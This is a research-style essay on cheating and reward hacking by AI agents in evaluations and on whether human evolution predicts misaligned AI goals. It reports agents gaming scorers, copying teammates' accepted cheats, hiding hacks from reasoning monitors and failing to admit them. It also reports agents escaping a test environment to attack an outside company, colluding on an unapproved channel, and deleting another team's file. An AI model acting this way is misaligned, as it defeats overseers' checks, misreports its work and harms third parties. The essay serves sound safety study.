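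Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within the task's limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that is out of scope or against the rules as cheating. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted it to. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, which had no honest solution because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

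The widest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design and gives figures for more of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
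|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

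### What a cheating rate depends on

Gray Swan and AISI count different things. Gray Swan's test covers tampering with a scorer, but it also covers reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In an example from Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent didn't fool a scoring program, so this is closer to carelessness with other people's property than to the empty list that passed for a sorted one.

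Instructions also change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. When stricter instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, a measure Kouremetis calls cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

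MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which closing one loophole left others open, as with Ofria's organisms. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

Different detection methods can give very different figures. Kouremetis notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. AISI likewise calls its rates lower bounds, because its automated monitor misses some cases. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because in AISI's tests they often failed to admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning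 often didn't mention it.

To make shortcuts easier to detect, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately adds exploitable flaws to a set of coding tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent used them. No person or other model has to judge each run. The benchmark only measures what agents do with the planted flaws, so it may miss an agent that exploits an unplanned one.

These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Real tasks may offer fewer shortcuts than test scenarios, or more, since many users never write a rule against cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, but a bigger problem is that nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out in total. People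 also complain only about cheating they notice, and a hack that passes every test is easy to miss.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run agents in large groups, like the one that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when such agents can see each other's work. Each agent got a programming problem where one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents from getting round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent whose program passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

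OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% of runs to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

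Vaid considers two reasons why agents might copy an accepted cheat. They might treat its acceptance as permission, or they might use it because it works when every honest program fails. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the recorded decision about it. Agents copied it 96% of the time when the record marked it as accepted, but 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned that decision. Permission therefore matters, but the method probably does too, since most agents still copied the cheat after the audit. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this gave only limited protection, as 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

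Lone agents with no cheat to copy cheated in 30 of 68 runs after reading one extra sentence, which explained that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents in a comparison group, who saw an empty team record instead of that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68 runs. The sentence described how the agents' work would be scored, and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. A score can therefore affect behaviour while a model is running, as well as through training.

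In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheat doesn't always spread. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

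These experiments are better evidence about causes than the trackers are, because Vaid changed one thing at a time. But they covered a narrow range of models and tasks. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and every agent worked on programming problems that nobody could solve honestly.

A case from July 2026 suggests that agents can also cooperate to cheat outside such experiments. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

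A low cheating rate matters more in a large group. At 0.8%, a group of 10,000 agents would produce about 80 cheating runs. If other agents can see those runs, and an automatic check has accepted them, the group's cheating rate could be far higher than a single agent's.

### Why the rates differ

The developers in Gray Swan's table all train their models by gradient descent against scores, but the highest rate of gaming is nearly 80 times the lowest, and some of the most capable models are near the top of the table. Rates also differ widely within Google, where Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If gaming were a fixed consequence of this kind of search, we would expect broadly similar rates, or rates that rose as the search got stronger. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training,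 have a substantial effect.

This is what we would expect if gradient descent follows whatever the score rewards. If a model can raise its score by cheating, the search will favour cheating. If developers repair the faulty tests or penalise the cheating they detect, the same search will favour something else. Training can also change how a model interprets a cheat, as in the experiments where instructions permitted the hacks in the training data.

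The evidence still fits a weaker form of the prediction. Search against an imperfect score seems to create a persistent tendency to exploit that score, which developers can greatly reduce with enough effort. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat, as did all but one of the 22 that Kouremetis tested under ordinary instructions. The low rates of cheating may result from developers' efforts, so they don't show that the tendency was weak to begin with.

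Nobody can tell from these records which part of the effort worked. The models in Gray Swan's table differ in size, data, scores and safety training, and developers publish little about most of these. To find the cause, someone would have to train versions of one model that differ in only one respect.

The ranking of companies also changes between studies. OpenAI's model cheated more than Anthropic's in the AISI figures that Axios gives, but less in Gray Swan's. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 resisted copying cheats much better than OpenAI's models did, but cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. These studies used different model versions and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that cheating rates are specific to the model and setting tested.

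### What a low rate leaves open

A model that rarely cheats in tests may have learned to do what its users want, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that its developers detect and penalise. Both rules fit the training data if the detector caught all the cheating in training, and both would produce a low measured rate of cheating on a test that uses a similar detector. They lead to different behaviour when the model finds a way to cheat that no detector covers, because only the first rule would stop the model from using it.

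In work from 2025 that Vaid summarises, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw training produce something like the second rule. They used a monitor that read a model's reasoning and could detect reward hacking. When they made the monitor's output part of the training score, models under strong optimisation kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid it. The monitor had become a proxy score, so a drop in detected hacks no longer meant that the models were hacking less.

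Ofria's organisms are an older example of the same problem. Anyone who looked only at the test environment would have concluded that the organisms reproduced slowly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers. A model could still recognise when a situation looks like a test, although the tracker's figures give no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra or any other model does this.

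Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 runs where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so one good result can establish little. Even on Vaid's problems, a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of not cheating in 84 independent runs. How Claude Opus 5.5 behaves when a test is obviously faulty is also only weak evidence of what it will do when a shortcut is subtle and the instructions don't mention it.

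Better evidence would come from tests in which the two rules lead to different behaviour, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Efroni partly does this by testing whether general instructions against cheating also prevent exploits that the instructions don't anticipate. An agent that avoids only the named shortcuts has probably learned a list of forbidden methods, but if it also avoids unfamiliar ones when it has no sign that anyone is checking, that is some evidence that it has learned what the rules are for.

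## What human evolution shows about goals produced by search

Natural selection is also a search, and it has produced minds. It scores organisms on what is usually called inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, counting copies that relatives pass on. Yet it produced people who want other things, and many of them use contraception. A search that scores AI systems on helpfulness might similarly produce systems that want something other than to help.

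### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how one search can produce another. Plants respond to their surroundings in ways that evolution tuned in advance. Humans also plan, so they can do things that never happened while they were evolving, such as building computers, and they rank their plans by aims other than spreading their genes. A decision not to have children may suit those aims but is very bad for genetic fitness. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

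Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained, in a passage quoted in a critical reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* gives the example of an AI that gains more power than it had in training and finds that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. In a second, stranger example, training leaves the AI with an odd internal preference, and what best satisfies it is as different from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

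*A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, responds to the objection that many people do want children. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, though anyone who mainly wanted to spread their genes would pay the bank. Births per woman have fallen in every region of the world since 1950. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that protects children from all disease by replacing the DNA in their cells with different machinery. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, because parents love their children rather than their children's genes. Soares had proposed a harsher test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), asking whether you would agree to be killed if something then used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

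These examples support the conclusion that a search can produce a capable mind whose aims differ from what the search scored. Concluding that we should expect this from AI training requires further premises. One defender of the book lists them: developers will find such gaps hard to notice and fix, and some gaps will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs. Human evolution provides little evidence that such gaps are hard to notice or fix, because nobody was trying to do either.

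### Whether evolution missed its target

Some critics dispute the history itself. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence has been hugely successful at spreading human genes. If intelligent species often stopped spreading their genes and died out, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, such as dinosaur cities, and we haven't found any. But we could also have found none because this kind of intelligence has evolved only once. We also can't infer from past population growth whether parents would accept the DNA treatment.

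*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness. It argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection produced the traits themselves, such as hunger or affection for children. Most of these traits still work in modern cities, so the post suggests that evolution may be evidence of robust generalisation. This correction is useful, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI. Developers want a model that is helpful in general, and this account of evolution suggests that they will get traits that were helpful in training. How well those traits serve people later depends on how much conditions change.

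### A genome and a set of weights

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is no evidence about AI. Evolution doesn't set anyone's values directly. It changes the genome, which specifies a brain that learns and what that brain finds rewarding, and each person then learns from the beginning. An ancient hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are therefore two training runs on different data, rather than one trained system moved to a new environment. Two such runs will usually differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so the human case makes trained systems look less stable than they are.

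Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Someone who knows only the score used to train the algorithm will struggle to predict the network's quirks. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight that produces the behaviour. They argue that this ties the result much more closely to the training data.

Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to learning about cars from a company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could ignore its record, since they don't use landmines. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope applies the same objection to attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

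Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights hold 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the genome's capacity.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but think it makes the outlook worse. They argue that a handful of genes could not hold complete instructions on when to lie, so genes for real friendship were a simpler way to make somebody look like a good friend. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversational habits, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendship.

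Training doesn't necessarily produce a complicated solution just because a network has room for one. Random networks that could represent almost any function still strongly favoured simple ones, and models fine-tuned on narrow kinds of bad behaviour tended to learn a broad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to rely on whatever made people honest, but little reason to expect training to favour pretence.

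Pope's objection also has a limit, because direct control over the weights doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Gradient descent adjusted every weight of the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to go right instead of getting the coin. This example shows that training a network can produce an unintended goal, so the modest conclusion no longer depends on evolution.

### Testing, retraining and new conditions

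Unlike natural selection, developers can anticipate new conditions. They can test a model in situations chosen to bring out bad behaviour, examine its activations and retrain it. Pope argues that people like ice cream because evolution gave them brains that reward them for eating such food, and eating it then made them want more. For AI, he recommends not rewarding bad behaviour, though he grants that this isn't easy when developers use learned scores whose details they don't know. Barnett and colleagues add that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

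One reply is that developers also select mostly on outward behaviour, and a model can pass their tests for more than one reason. For example, some OpenAI models learned to hide their cheating from the monitor that helped to score them. Retraining corrects the faults that people detect, so it is a big advantage over natural selection only if they detect the important ones.

Another reply is that conditions will change after training in a way that developers can't fully test. The book distinguishes the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers can correct their mistakes before that point, but after it their methods have to work the first time. To find out how a model would use that much power, they would have to make it that powerful or convince it that it already was.

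Barnett and colleagues deny that the line is so sharp. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would give people a chance to see problems and correct them. This should help with any fault that appears at that stage, but less with a system that behaves well only because it isn't yet strong enough to succeed at anything else.

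The speed of the change matters too. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Modern contraception therefore spread long before humans could evolve much in response. Pope doesn't expect a jump of this kind in AI, because developers already spend most of their computation on training the network itself. But he accepts that AI systems could speed up AI research enough to cause very fast progress. Developers would then have less time to test each new system, though, unlike evolution, they could decide to slow down.

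### Human behaviour in the training data

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty and kindness from human writing. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that further training can connect such concepts to a model's behaviour. For example, some models recognise when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently try to guide them out of it.

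Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as Bensinger did, that a system can predict people without resembling them. This is true, but we can't infer from it which human patterns a model will adopt once developers train it to act. Human data seem to make both good and bad patterns easy to reach, as the experiments with insecure code suggest.

The two sides also disagree about what AI misbehaviour shows. The book's online appendix cites blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitic outbursts as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings and are rare in chatbots. A commenter on their essay thought this missed the danger, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

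### Learning within one lifetime

Many critics of the evolutionary argument prefer to compare training with what happens in one person's brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes matches the parts as follows:

| Human | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code that trains and runs the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

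*The evolution argument sucks* concedes that it has no better analogy than evolution, but a commenter there proposes comparing a network's training to learning in the human brain. The brain's reward circuits correspond to the training score, and a person's values correspond to whatever the network learns. Evolution doesn't appear in the table because engineers write the code. The commenter considers this analogy closer to how language models work, since brains and networks both learn by prediction and reinforcement, partly from language, through many small local changes. The commenter thinks experiments on language models are more relevant still.

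Comparing training to a child's upbringing predicts a closer link between training and values than comparing it to evolution does. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, and who will very probably come to think so too. But evolution equipped the child's brain to care about other people's approval, and a network lacks this tendency unless training supplies something similar.

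People come to love particular friends, places and hobbies that went along with reward, but few care about the activity of their reward circuits itself. A model trained on human approval could similarly come to value things that usually accompanied approval, rather than approval itself. Byrnes rejects the evolutionary comparison but still expects it to be very difficult to get the intended goals into a system built along the lines of his table.

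Buckman disagrees with this way of matching the parts in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Developers train a model on an internet's worth of text in one phase and use it in another, but people have no such division between phases. If training corresponds to evolution, what a person learns in a lifetime might correspond to what a model picks up from its prompt and its work so far. Vaid's agents learned in this way when they copied a teammate's cheat.

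### One case, and what breeding adds

Suppose we start by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often a search produces a mind with different aims. Observing one case, human evolution, raises the estimated chance for the next search from 1/2 to 2/3. That leaves a 1/3 chance of alignment, which is much higher than "vanishingly unlikely". The estimate also assumes that the next search resembles the first, which Pope denies. Counting other animals as extra cases would add little, because they all evolved through the same narrow genetic channel.

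Selective breeding is more informative because breeders, like developers, choose both the conditions and the traits they reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the results in dogs as somewhat reassuring. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred foxes for tameness over many generations. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks people bred for friendliness and obedience would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, but that the method could plausibly fail at abilities far beyond that range.

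Breeding can also change traits that nobody is selecting for. A MIRI staff member pointed out that breeders who wanted the look of bulldogs and pugs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The same person compared AI training to the evolution of the tiger's coat. The coat hides the tiger from prey that can't easily tell orange from green, but people see it as bright orange, because selection acted only on what the prey could see. Breeders begin with an animal whose nature they know fairly well, while developers begin with random weights. But developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which lets them train abilities that breeding couldn't produce in a dog, such as speaking English.

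Evolution could also act on AI systems directly. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. As long as people decide which systems to copy, the process is closer to breeding, and people can select against any such drives they detect. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, the ones that spread fastest would become the most common, whatever their developers had wanted.
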